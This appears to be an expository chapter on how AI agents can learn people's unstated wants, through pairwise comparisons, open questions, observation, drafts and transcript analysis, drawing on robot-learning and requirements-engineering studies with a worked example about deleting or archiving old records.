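| Demonstration | "Please sort one folder while I watch." | Observation |
| Edge case to label | "Should I archive this unsigned contract?" | Card sorting |
| Comparison | "Which of these two archives is better?" | Ranking |

An open question lets the person bring up anything, but the agent then has to interpret the reply. A demonstration shows several things the person wants at once, mixed with habits and mistakes. An edge case is an example chosen because the agent can't tell how to classify it. A comparison only requires the person to pick one of two options, and it has the simplest mathematics of the four forms.

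### How a choice updates the estimate

Suppose a person with intent θ would get reward R(A) from option A and R(B) from option B. Agents commonly assume that the probability of the person choosing A is

P(A) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))].

This is the logistic choice formula, also called the Bradley–Terry model after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If the options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. As the difference in reward grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the better option, but never certain to. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at a very high value they almost never make a mistake.

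The formula is a user model, so the agent can use it directly in Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot carrying coffee past someone at a desk can take path A or path B, which are identical except that A stays a metre further from the person. The robot considers it equally likely that the person values the extra metre at 2 and that they don't care about it. With β set to 1, a person who cares will choose A with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't will choose it with probability 0.5.

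If the person chooses A, the robot's probability that they care rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If they choose A again in a second comparison of the same kind, it rises to 0.76. If they had chosen B the first time, it would have fallen to 0.19.

The robot learns slowly this way. The first comparison has an expected information gain of about 0.13 bits, and no choice between two options can yield more than one bit. If the person had said "please keep that away from me", the robot could have been nearly sure after that one sentence.

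Comparisons are more useful for learning about trade-offs. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take path A or path B, and A is a metre further from the person but a metre closer to their laptop. People can easily say that they want the coffee kept away from both, but few could say how many times more they care about one than the other. If they keep choosing A over B, the robot learns that distance from the person matters more. By varying the distances, it can estimate how much more.

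Robots usually represent the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. The weights are then the intent that the robot tries to learn. A comparison can reveal the weight of a feature in the sum, but it can't add a missing feature, just as Bayes' rule can't add an intent that the agent never considered.

### Open questions from a language model

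Until recently, an agent had no good way to turn a free-form answer into an estimate of what someone wanted. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, posted in 2023 and published in 2025) was an early test of whether language models could do this. In its approach, Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE), a language model questioned people about the articles they would like to read, about a moral problem, and about a small software requirement, namely which email addresses a system should accept as valid.

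The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up edge cases for people to label. It then had to answer new cases the way each person wanted. People's replies were often more informative than instructions they wrote on their own or examples they labelled, and they reported that replying took less effort. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

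GATE scored each method by how well the model could predict a person's decisions, which is a better measure for an agent than the number of requirements on a list. But it did not test questions that offer a choice between two options, so it doesn't show whether open questions would have beaten them.

### Comparisons aimed at what the robot missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a weakness of demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may think carefully about the laptop and hardly at all about how close the cup comes to them. The robot then learns something false about how far away they want the cup. The standard method starts a series of comparisons from this false belief, so the first few comparisons only correct the mistake.

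Their robot first sorts the features into three groups: relevant features the teacher attended to, relevant features the teacher neglected, and irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. It separates the first two groups by looking for patterns in the demonstrations, using a method from earlier work. A language model identifies the irrelevant features by judging each feature ten times, and the majority decides. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the teacher attended to, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior.

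From then on, the robot picks the comparison with the highest information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so it tends to pick pairs of paths that differ on those. Ruling out the irrelevant features also leaves it fewer useless questions to ask, such as the earlier one about folder names.

The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes with a robot arm, for 20 combinations of neglected features. On average, the informed prior recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The biggest difference was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a scene where the simulated teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

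Before a set of comparisons, the robot can also display a message such as "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and ask the person to focus on that. This makes the comparison more like a question in a structured interview, since the person knows what the questioner wants to learn.

#### The study with people

Twelve people then took part in a study of the coffee task. Each tried both the standard and the informed prior, with and without the explanation. In each of these four combinations, they answered ten comparisons for a robot that had not learned about the laptop and ten for one that had not learned about the person. Both robots began from simulated demonstrations, so participants only had to answer comparisons.

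The informed prior and the explanation each improved the reward the robot recovered by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. The average gain was 1.4 times its standard deviation across participants with the informed prior alone, 1.6 times with the explanation alone, and 5.8 times with both, so the combined gain was very consistent from person to person.

With the explanation, participants also found the comparisons easier to answer and understood their purpose better. They rated their workload at about 17 out of 100 with it and about 25 without it, whichever prior the robot used. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant liked getting a cue about what to pay attention to, while another preferred to balance the features without help.

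These results are weaker evidence about unspoken wants than they first appear, because Merker and colleagues told the participants what to want: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. A participant who has read "stay away from the laptop" and is then asked to focus on the laptop only has to pick the path farther from it. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to estimate. The study shows that targeted comparisons can recover a goal that the person already has clearly in mind, but many of the stakeholders in the Swedish interviews had no such goal.

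The simulations also suggest that an agent shouldn't keep directing attention to one thing. When only one feature was neglected, the explanations helped at first, but the robot performed worse as the comparisons went on. It kept learning that the feature mattered without learning how to weigh it against the others. The standard method eventually did worse with explanations than without them.

### Whether agents rely too much on comparisons

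In the software experiments, ranking did worse than interviews, and scaling was less efficient and harder to apply. If analysts get more from an interview, a robot that asks only "A or B?" may be using one of the poorer techniques because its formula is convenient.

But the charge rests partly on how researchers scored the techniques. An interviewee can mention ten requirements in one answer, while a ranking covers only the items the analyst put on the cards, so ranking was bound to lose on a count of information. The researchers didn't check whether ranking gave a better idea of how much each requirement mattered, which is where the mathematics suggests comparisons should do well. The scaling exercises are also a poor guide to the effort of making comparisons, since rating a whole set of items takes more work than choosing between two.

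Some direct evidence on effort comes from Merker and colleagues, who compared the workload of their participants who received explanations with that of 12 people from an earlier study who had demonstrated corrections to a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and without the physical part it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7. Comparisons therefore took less physical effort, but there is little sign that they took much less mental effort. The main advantage found here would not carry over to an assistant that works through text, because its users have no robot arm to move.

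A comparison is also easy for the machine to learn from. For a long time that was a good reason to prefer comparisons, but it is a weaker reason now that language models can interpret ordinary replies, as they do in GATE and in REVOIR, the system described in the previous section. The interpretation can be wrong, but so can the logistic formula, which assumes that people's mistakes follow a particular pattern.

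The criticism is strongest when the agent doesn't yet know which features matter. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot starts with a list of candidate features, and participants can't add to it. A fixed list is reasonable for a task involving a cup of coffee on a desk. But an agent planning someone's wedding shouldn't start by asking them to compare pairs of seating plans, because it might go through twenty comparisons about table sizes before finding out that two guests are divorced from each other.

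So the evidence gives a reason to doubt that agents should start with comparisons or ask only comparisons, but it doesn't show that they should use fewer of them once the features are known. To settle that, researchers would have to give people the same amount of time with open questions and with comparisons, and then measure how well the agent served them. Neither the software reviews nor the robot study did this.

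### Broad, then specific, then comparative

A natural way to combine the forms is to start with a broad question, then ask specific ones, and finish with comparisons. With the old records, the agent might first ask what the person means by cleaning up. If they say the shared drive is full, it could ask which records they still use and whether the law requires them to keep any. It could then show them two plans, one that frees more space and one that keeps more files easy to access.

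The case for starting broad is mostly practical, because an analyst has to know something about a subject to write a useful questionnaire but can hold an open interview knowing almost nothing. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo, in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection*, include advice of this kind in a framework for choosing among 15 techniques. The framework rates each technique against 16 features of a project, such as how well the stakeholders can explain themselves and how far the work has progressed. Of the 240 ratings, 17 (7%) were supported by experiments and another 80 (33%) by expert opinion. The researchers based the remaining 143 on their own experience and reasoning.

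Carrizo and colleagues then tried the framework on 11 master's students, who had to specify a control system for a battery recycling plant. Each student questioned an informant in two half-hour sessions, with a day in between to analyse the answers. Some used the framework to choose their techniques, and the rest chose for themselves. All of them used an open interview in the first session, which the researchers consider suitable for that stage, and the two groups did about equally well.

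The experiment can't support the second step of the sequence, changing technique once the basics are clear, because the paper's two tables of results for the second session contradict each other. In the analysis, students using the framework found 9.8 requirements on average, and those who chose for themselves found 6.2. The list of individual results has the groups the other way round. One of the tables must be mislabelled, and if it is the analysis, the framework made the students worse at finding requirements. The interview studies provide better support, since prepared questions generally did better than improvised ones, but those studies didn't test whether the prepared questions should come after an open one.

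The robot study is the closest evidence for leaving comparisons until last. The robot watched demonstrations, a broader form of input, before it began its comparisons, and the comparisons worked best when it aimed them at what the demonstrations had missed. But although the researchers varied what the robot believed when it began the comparisons, they never tried putting the comparisons first.

The order as a whole is therefore a conjecture, and there are good reasons to depart from it for some tasks. If a request has only two plausible readings, the agent can skip the broad question and ask "Delete or archive?" Someone who struggles to describe what they want might find it easier to start with two examples and say what is wrong with each. The agent may then learn more from their explanation than from which example they choose.

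## What people know but cannot say

An open question or a comparison helps only if the person can supply what the agent is missing. Often they can't, or it doesn't occur to them to mention it. Requirements researchers call the missing part tacit knowledge and usually trace the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi noted that the police had partly got round this by showing witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that they could recognise features they couldn't describe.

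### Four reasons people leave things out

Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, objects that some studies apply it to knowledge people were well aware of having, and suggests reserving it for cases where people act on knowledge they don't know they have. Requirements researchers have kept the wider meaning. *Unknown knowns*, a paper for a panel discussion, covers customers who hold knowledge back for their own advantage, don't realise that it matters, try to explain it and fail, or are unaware of having it.

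Whether people hold something back on purpose depends on their motives. The other cases can be sorted by what an agent could do about them. The matches in the last column are inferences from how the techniques work.

| Why the person doesn't say it | Example with the old records | What may bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| They do it from habit and no longer notice | They open a client's last contract before every call | Watching them work |
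| It seems too obvious to mention | They never counted current clients' files as "old" | Telling them what the agent assumes |
| It doesn't come to mind | The law requires them to keep some invoices | A question on that topic |
| They can only recognise it on sight | They would find one arrangement of folders easier to use | A draft |

*Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) gives an example of something that seemed too obvious to mention. An art historian wanted software to help work out who had painted a picture. He knew that many of the photographs he needed existed only on paper, but he thought this was irrelevant to the software. The analyst found out by asking whether the pictures were JPEG or TIFF files. The question was useful because it revealed the analyst's false assumption that the photographs were all digital,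 which the historian could then correct.

Not everyone agrees that habitual knowledge is beyond words. Zappavigna (2007) argues in *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method* that Polanyi underrated language, because speakers follow grammatical patterns unconsciously and may express what they know through them. If so, a transcript can contain more than the speaker meant to say.

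### The grid of knowns and unknowns

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. *Unpacking Tacit Knowledge for Requirements Engineering* (Gervasi et al., 2013) added the missing combination, the unknown known, and applied all four to communication between a customer and an analyst.

| Type | Meaning | Example with the old records |
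|---|---|---|
| Known known | The person has told the analyst | The shared drive is full |
| Known unknown | The analyst knows there is something to ask about | How old a record must be to count as old |
| Unknown known | The person knows it, and the analyst doesn't suspect it | An auditor asks for the same invoices every March |
| Unknown unknown | Neither has thought of it | A new law on keeping records |

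Tacit knowledge in the broad sense is the unknown known. An agent can plan a question about a known unknown, but it can't plan one for the last two rows.

A person may be the wrong one to ask about their own unknown unknowns. Ferrari and colleagues interviewed a customer, a mechanical engineer, who said that a new rule obliged him to get offers from every seller of a component. The analyst doubted that this was possible and pressed him, and it turned out that he didn't know what the rule required. The analyst needed to read the rule or find someone who had. In the case of the old records, an agent that suspects a legal duty might do better to look up the law than to rely on the user's memory of it.

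### What a missing want does to the calculation

Suppose the person who said "clean up old records" might have a third intent, to delete the records except those the law requires them to keep. Someone with this intent answers "delete" when asked "Delete or archive?", because the exception doesn't come to mind. If the agent then deletes everything, the reward is −100. If it archives everything, the person is within the law and the reward is 6. The other figures are the same as before, and the probabilities are now the true ones.

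| Action | Wants all deleted (0.7) | Wants an archive (0.2) | Wants deletion, except what the law protects (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 10 | −40 | −100 |
| Archive everything | 6 | 10 | 6 |

An agent that hasn't thought of the third intent still assigns probabilities of 0.8 to deletion and 0.2 to archiving. It expects a reward of 6.8 from archiving without asking, and expects a reliable answer to add 3.2, so it asks. Eight times in ten the person says "delete". The agent is now certain, so it deletes everything and expects a reward of 10. But averaged over all three intents, asking and then obeying the answer earns −1, while archiving without asking would have earned 6.8. Asking therefore lowers the average reward by 7.8, even though everyone answers honestly.

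This doesn't contradict the proof that information never has negative value. The proof is about the reward the agent itself expects, and this agent doesn't account for the case that causes the harm.

The agent also wouldn't ask about the law. Nothing on its list of intents depends on the law, so it would value the question at zero, and below zero after subtracting the penalty for asking.

Even a small probability changes this. Suppose the person has said "delete" and the agent gives the third intent a probability of 1%. The question "Does the law require you to keep any of these?" is now worth 1.06, because a "yes" would lead the agent to archive, for a reward of 6 instead of −100. If asking carries a penalty of 2, the question is worth asking once the probability passes about 2%.

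An agent that starts with the true probabilities has a different problem, because neither question is worth anything on its own. If the person says "delete", the legal risk still makes archiving the best action. If they say that the law doesn't apply, archiving is still best because they may have wanted an archive. Together, though, the two answers would raise the expected reward from 6.8 to 9.6. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would ask neither question and archive everything, which is safe but gives up that gain.

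To allow for intents missing from its list, an agent can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it then has to estimate how well each action would turn out under an intent it can't describe. It could assume that anything irreversible would turn out badly, which would favour archiving or asking an open question, but that is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow from the mathematics. Language models can also generate intents that a programmer would have left off the list. A model trained on text about record-keeping laws may well include them here, but it is much less likely to include a promise the person once made to a former client to keep a file.

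### Topics that nobody raises

Analysts can guard against missing topics with a checklist. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What stakeholders will or will not say*, interviewed requirements professionals and drew up 30 topics that an elicitation interview might cover. They then surveyed business people about how likely they were to bring up each one without being asked. Analysts can use the results to prepare questions on the topics that stakeholders tend not to raise themselves. The survey recorded what people expected to mention, which may differ from what they mention in a real interview.

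*Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner, 2012) explains why people stay silent using default logic, a formal theory of how people reason with rules that have unstated exceptions. A default rule lets someone draw a conclusion when a condition holds and nothing they already know contradicts the conclusion. In the paper's example, an employee chooses transport companies for fragile goods. She knows that a company owns its vehicles and knows of nothing to suggest that it runs late, so she believes that it is punctual. When she tells an analyst that punctuality matters, she may not mention the rule about vehicles. She may think it is none of the analyst's concern, be reluctant to share it, or not know that she uses it. A system that leaves the rule out will then choose different companies than she would.

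Burnay and colleagues advise the analyst to keep asking what lies behind each statement until the person reaches something they know rather than assume. The analyst also needs to know when a rule holds, and the paper gives six headings for this: items, rules, localization, activity, relationship and granularity. Under "rules", the analyst asks about laws, cultures and habits, which is where the duty to keep records would come up.

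To test the headings, the researchers gave 260 students a short story in which means of transport with their own infrastructure are usually reliable, but trains have lately become unreliable. The students had to decide whether to trust boats. Each questionnaire changed a detail of the story that fell under one heading. When the story was set in Belgium in the present, 44% of students applied the general rule and trusted the boats. When it was set in 1948, 24% did, and when it was set in 2025, then more than a decade away, 7% did. People's assumptions evidently depend on circumstances that an analyst might not think to ask about. But the researchers didn't test whether analysts who use the headings discover more requirements.

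An agent could go through a checklist by itself, since thirty extra questions would exhaust a user's patience. It could add an intent wherever one seems possible and ask only where the calculation shows that the answer is worth having. In the records example, the topic "laws" would lead the agent to give the third intent a probability above zero.

### Ambiguity as a clue

People sometimes reveal unspoken knowledge by saying something that doesn't quite make sense. Ferrari and colleagues explain this using Gervasi and colleagues' framework. A customer has something relevant in mind but can't express it fully, so they say something related. The analyst can't interpret the remark, or finds that it conflicts with what the customer said earlier. If the analyst points this out, the customer's explanation often brings out what they had left unsaid.

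The evidence for this comes from 34 simulated interviews. Eleven experts in fields such as medicine and agronomy and seven software engineers brought ideas for new software, and the same analyst interviewed them all without prepared questions. He marked 232 remarks as ambiguous. In one interview, a physician wanted software to stop family doctors from sending patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily. Later he complained that family doctors prescribe an antihistamine when the patient needs an antibiotic. The analyst pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician decided that his main aim was to help family doctors recognise when a condition might be severe.

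Ferrari and colleagues judged that 96% of the ambiguities in the experts' interviews, and 91% of those in the engineers', brought out something previously unspoken. The experts mostly revealed facts about their field (61%), and the engineers mostly revealed unstated requirements (59%). In 12% of the experts' cases and 16% of the engineers', neither side had thought of the information before. Ferrari and colleagues warn against treating these figures as confirmation, since they conducted the interviews, invented the categories and did the counting. The study also didn't include a comparison with follow-up questions about remarks that seemed clear, which might have revealed a good deal too.

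The method fails when the analyst misreads a remark without noticing. A public administration expert used "program" to mean his office, which a software analyst could easily misread. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) found that reviewing interviews afterwards revealed many ambiguities that analysts had missed at the time. An agent could reread its conversation before acting, with almost no burden on the user.

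An agent that uses Bayes' rule can also miss the clue. Suppose its list of intents contains only deleting and archiving, and its user model sorts replies to "Delete or archive?" into "delete", "archive" and "something else". It expects "something else" from 2% of people who want deletion and 8% of those who want an archive. The person replies, "Whatever keeps the auditors happy." The agent's probabilities for deletion and archiving move from 80% and 20% to 50% each, as if the reply were ordinary evidence for archiving. But the user model gave such a reply only a 3.2% chance of occurring, and Bayes' rule discards that figure when it rescales the probabilities. An agent that kept the figure would have a warning that its list of intents may be incomplete, and a reason to ask what the auditors want.

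### Watching people work

Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, argued that asking has limits which better wording can't remove. People can do many things that they can't describe. A questionnaire relies on its questions meaning the same to everyone, and thinking aloud requires people to talk without a real listener, although they normally shape what they say for their listener. Goguen and Linde recommended that analysts first study people in their normal surroundings, then record and closely analyse their conversations only for the problems that seemed most important, because such analysis takes a lot of time.

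Contextual inquiry, which Beyer and Holtzblatt describe in *Contextual Design* (1998), is a more practical version. Like an apprentice, the analyst sits with someone doing their normal work, asks about each step as it happens, and offers interpretations for the person to correct. These questions are easier to answer than interview questions because the person can point at what they are talking about.

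*Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) reports what this kind of watching added at DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 ship inspectors, called surveyors, used to plan inspections and report faults. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested the new system with them over video calls every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, then spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors on board, at times crawling through storage tanks behind them.

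Some of what the researchers saw was habit. Minutes after boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check the lights certified for explosive surroundings, and he went on to find numerous other faults. He put the decision down to experience and a "gut feeling". Surveyors notice clues such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a nervous crew. The researchers couldn't turn this skill into requirements, but seeing it convinced them that the software should let surveyors follow their instincts.

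Surveyors had left other details out of interviews because they didn't think them worth mentioning, and had described their work as simpler and more regular than it was. They depend on the goodwill of the captain and crew, who open hatches and stop maintenance work for them. Surveyors and crew plan the day together over coffee, gathered round a checklist on paper or on the surveyor's screen, and the developers didn't know that their software played a part in this. Surveyors also record faults during short, unpredictable breaks, for instance while the crew tests a tank for gas. The application for recording faults took too many taps to use in these breaks, so surveyors took photographs or wrote notes by hand.

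Sporsem and colleagues' findings suggest that observation may have an advantage over structured interviews, at least for experts whose work is hard to describe. They note a common view that no technique does. Their findings come from one company, and they didn't compare two groups of developers. They believe a few days of observation could have saved many hours of development, but they didn't measure the saving.

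Observation takes time and money. The developers would have had to travel, buy protective equipment and stop programming. What they learned would also have depended partly on what happened that day.

An AI agent with access to someone's files and messages can observe them far more easily, but it sees only what passes through the computer. DNV had added a chat function, hoping to collect surveyors' discussions of difficult problems. The surveyors used it for simple matters and telephoned each other about the complicated ones. An agent that learned from the chats would conclude that surveyors rarely face hard problems.

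An AI system that learns by watching people could also mistake a workaround for a preference. Surveyors who write notes by hand may do so only because the application is awkward. Inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this error if it assumes that people do what suits them best and ignores what their tools prevent them from doing. Constant observation also reduces people's privacy, which could be worse for them than answering a few extra questions.

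### Showing a draft

Some wants form only when people have something to react to. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, wrote in 2000 that users asked about an interactive system often answer "I'll know it when I see it". *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) describes an experiment in which seven teams built the same small program, of between 2,000 and 4,000 instructions. Four teams wrote a specification first, and three built a prototype and revised it.

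The prototyping teams wrote roughly 40% less code with 45% less effort, and their programs performed about as well. People rated these programs easier to use and to learn, but somewhat lower on functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs that were easier to integrate.

The experiment compared three teams with four, so one unusually good team could have shifted the averages. Some of the saving may also have come from building less, since the prototyped programs were rated lower on functionality. The higher ratings for ease of use are the result most relevant to unspoken wants, because people find ease of use hard to specify but can judge it quickly on screen. But the experiment compared finished products and didn't record which wants the prototypes had brought out.

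Showing a person a draft is a useful way to ask what they want when the agent's list of possible intents is incomplete. The question "Delete or archive?" invites one of two replies. A list of what the agent is about to delete lets the person say "not the payroll files", even if the agent has never considered payroll. The list has to be short enough to read. Nobody will check 4,000 file names, but they may check twelve lines such as "invoices, 2019 to 2021, 312 files".

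When an analyst uses a prototype, most of the work is in building it. A language model can write a plan or a sample page in seconds, so Boehm and colleagues' effort figures are a poor guide to how much work a draft takes an agent. Most of the work is now in examining the draft, which the person has to do.

A draft can also narrow what people think about. A person shown folders arranged by year may discuss which years to combine and never mention that they look everything up by client. Showing two very different drafts, one arranged by year and one by client, would make this less likely, but they would take longer to examine. Asking a broad question before showing any draft can also help.

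An action the agent can't undo makes a poor draft. Before deleting records, the agent should therefore show the user which ones it plans to delete, or move them somewhere recoverable. Even then, people may miss problems that appear only in use. The DNV surveyors tested their software at a desk, on a video call, with no crew waiting for them to finish. Similarly, someone who approves the deletion of old files in December may not remember until March that an auditor needs them.

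### Inferring wants from a transcript

A language model can also read what someone has said and suggest things they may want but never mentioned. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, June 2026) describes LENS, a system that does this with interview transcripts. The researchers tested LENS at eSentire, a cybersecurity company, on twelve interviews of about an hour each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model.

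LENS first extracts the requirements that people stated outright. It then rereads the transcript, together with those requirements and a description of the company's software tools, and proposes "latent" requirements. Each one comes with the passage that prompted it, the problem it would solve, the tools that could provide it and the expected benefit.

One of the researchers listed the stated requirements, and the company's experts checked the list. At its best setting, LENS found every requirement on the list, but only 73% of what it extracted was correct (16 of 22 items). Most of the errors came from treating a description as a request. When someone mentioned doing a task by hand, LENS sometimes recorded that they wanted to automate it.

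In the second step, it proposed 104 latent requirements. Two experts from the company who were not authors rated how much time each requirement would save compared with doing the task by hand.

| Expected time saving | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 26.9% | 56.7% |
| Moderate | 46.2% | 20.2% |
| Uncertain | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| None | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Negative | 8.7% | 15.4% |

The two experts expected, on average, 75% of the proposals to save time. They agreed only moderately about which ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both said that the proposals were often new to them. In about half of their comments they complained of missing technical detail, and in another 16% they said that a proposal was beyond what the company's tools could do.

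The 75% measures usefulness, and a useful feature may still be unwanted. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity for introducing software, which is a looser test than whether a stakeholder would ask for the feature if they thought of it. The experts estimated time savings, but the researchers didn't go back and ask the people interviewed whether they wanted the features. They regard the proposals as starting points for discussion and say that their definition should also cover whether a proposal is lawful, ethical and acceptable to stakeholders. They also had no list of people's unspoken wants, so they couldn't measure how many LENS missed.

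People aren't always sure of wants they have stated themselves. Burnay, Bouraga and colleagues (2020), in *What Lies Behind Requirements?*, asked 98 students and staff at the University of Namur what they wanted from a new website for their courses. Participants wrote 632 statements, rated the qualities of each, and then confirmed 353 of them (56%) as things they actually wanted. Rating the statements may have made participants doubt them, but an agent should still expect people to reject some of the wants it infers.

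One of the LENS proposals shows how a useful change can be unwelcome to some of the people it affects. A team lead had described assessing the company's security analysts, which included listening to each analyst's calls for about two hours a month. LENS proposed that software transcribe every call and screen it for quality, which it estimated would save the lead 30 to 60 minutes per analyst each month. The lead might welcome that, but the analysts might not want software checking all their calls.

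## How the questioner changes the answer

In the records example, people sometimes answered wrongly because they had misread the question or were in a hurry. Mistakes like these can go in any direction, but mistakes caused by the interviewer tend to favour what the interviewer already believed. An agent that hears its own error repeated back will become more confident in it. The proof that information never has negative value doesn't cover this case.

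### False facts from the analyst

Psychologists first studied the misinformation effect in eyewitnesses. People who hear something false after an event often recall it later in place of what they saw. Even a single word in a question can influence the answer. The LibreTexts textbook page *The Misinformation Effect* describes a 1974 study in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed films of car accidents to 45 American students and asked how fast the cars had been going. The students' estimates were higher when the verb for the collision was "smashed" than when it was "contacted".

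Appan and Browne (2012) tested in an experiment whether misinformation from analysts affects the requirements users give. The experiment dealt with facts and beliefs that users had acquired through their own experience in a business. Misinformation made their requirements less accurate. The effect was larger in interviews than in surveys, as Appan and Browne had predicted from research in social psychology. One plausible reason is that contradicting someone in conversation is awkward, especially if they seem to be an expert.

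An analyst can introduce misinformation unintentionally. Suppose the person with the old records says, "We hardly ever open anything from before 2020." Later the agent asks, "Since you don't use the files from before 2020, should I compress them or delete them?" The person does open a 2018 contract about twice a year, but because the question is worded as if the matter were settled, they may just choose one of the options. If the agent then records that nobody uses the older files, its own misreading becomes a requirement.

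Questions can also affect memory without including anything false. In retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling some items makes related ones harder to recall. Appan and Browne (2010) found this effect in experiments on requirements elicitation, over short and longer periods, and offered it as one explanation for missing requirements. An agent that asks several detailed questions about invoices might therefore make the person less likely to think of payroll files. Appan and Browne considered the effect a threat to iterative development as well as to traditional methods, so a second conversation may not recover what the first one left out.

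### What a leading question costs

Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I delete them?" Everyone who wants deletion says yes. A share q of the people who want an archive also say yes, perhaps because they assume the agent has checked. The agent trusts every answer.

The rewards and probabilities are the same as in the original example with two intents. The 80% who want deletion get it, for a reward of 10. Those who want an archive receive 10 if they say no and −40 if they say yes. The expected reward is therefore

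0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × (−40)] = 10 − 10q.

Archiving without asking earns 6.8, and asking earns 10 − 10q, where q is the share of people wanting an archive who agree to deletion. The agent would therefore do better not to ask when q is above 32%. If asking carries a penalty of 2, the threshold falls to 12%.

The agent wouldn't notice the problem. It believes every yes is sincere, so it expects a reward of 10 whatever the value of q.

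"Shall I archive them?" is just as leading but much safer. If a share q of the people who want deletion agree to an archive instead, they still get a reward of 6, so the expected reward is 10 − 3.2q.

| Share who agree against their own wishes | "Shall I delete them?" | "Shall I archive them?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.7 |
| 32% | 6.8 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 6.8 |

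Even if everyone agrees to the archive, the agent does no worse than if it had archived without asking, apart from the penalty for the question. This example suggests a rule of thumb that an agent that has to ask a yes-or-no question should propose the action that would do less harm if the person agreed to it by mistake. The rule assumes that people who want the proposed action don't say no.

An agent can avoid most of the loss if its user model allows for people who agree too easily. After a yes, it would estimate the probability that the person wants deletion as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2q). When q passes 32%, that estimate falls below the roughly 93% the agent needs to delete anything, so it archives whatever the answer. Asking then wastes the person's time but does no other harm.

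Asking "Are you sure?" may not help. If the same people agree both times for the same reason, the second yes adds almost no information. An agent that treats the two answers as independent evidence will become more certain without learning anything.

### What knowledge of the subject does

In *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012) found that students who knew a customer's field asked more questions specific to it. Two groups of students interviewed each other in class and then interviewed real customers for their graduation projects. With real customers, teams who knew the field asked an average of 4.7 questions specific to it, compared with 1.0 for teams who didn't. The difference was smaller in the class interviews, at 2.6 against 1.7. The number of general questions, such as how many people would use the system, didn't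 differ significantly.

Hadar and colleagues also collected 239 statements from students about the effects of knowing the field. Only 17 described harm, and 15 of these came from students who knew the field. These students said they held on to their own view of the problem, struggled when the customer contradicted it, or skipped questions that seemed trivial. One wrote of an unasked question, "I have basically decided the answer for the customer".

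Five experienced analysts took these dangers more seriously, and all agreed that knowledge could make an analyst's point of view rigid. One admitted to interrupting customers when the answer seemed obvious, and sometimes finding out later that it was wrong. Another said that a consultancy can earn its fee fastest by repeating its last project, so its analysts may not want to hear how the new customer differs.

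Specific questions don't necessarily produce better requirements, and Hadar and colleagues didn't measure whether they did. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo measured interview results. Fourteen master's students each held two open interviews of about half an hour, one about a familiar subject (a text messaging system) and one about an unfamiliar one (a battery recycling plant). The researchers compared each student's written report with a prepared list of about 50 concepts, processes and requirements. After a course on requirements engineering, 13 of the students repeated the exercise with university enrolment as the familiar subject and stock trading as the unfamiliar one.

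Neither round alone showed a significant effect of knowledge. In the two rounds combined, students found 7.3 percentage points more of the list for familiar subjects, which was much smaller than the other differences.

| Comparison | Difference in share of the list found |
|---|---|
| Familiar subject rather than unfamiliar | 7.3 points |
| After the course rather than before | 20.9 points |
| One interviewee rather than the other | 26.7 points |

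The course may not be the only cause of the second difference. By the second round, the students had more practice and were asking about different systems. The lecturer who taught the course also played one of the two customers. The measure of knowledge is also imperfect, because 10 of the 13 students said they were familiar with stock trading.

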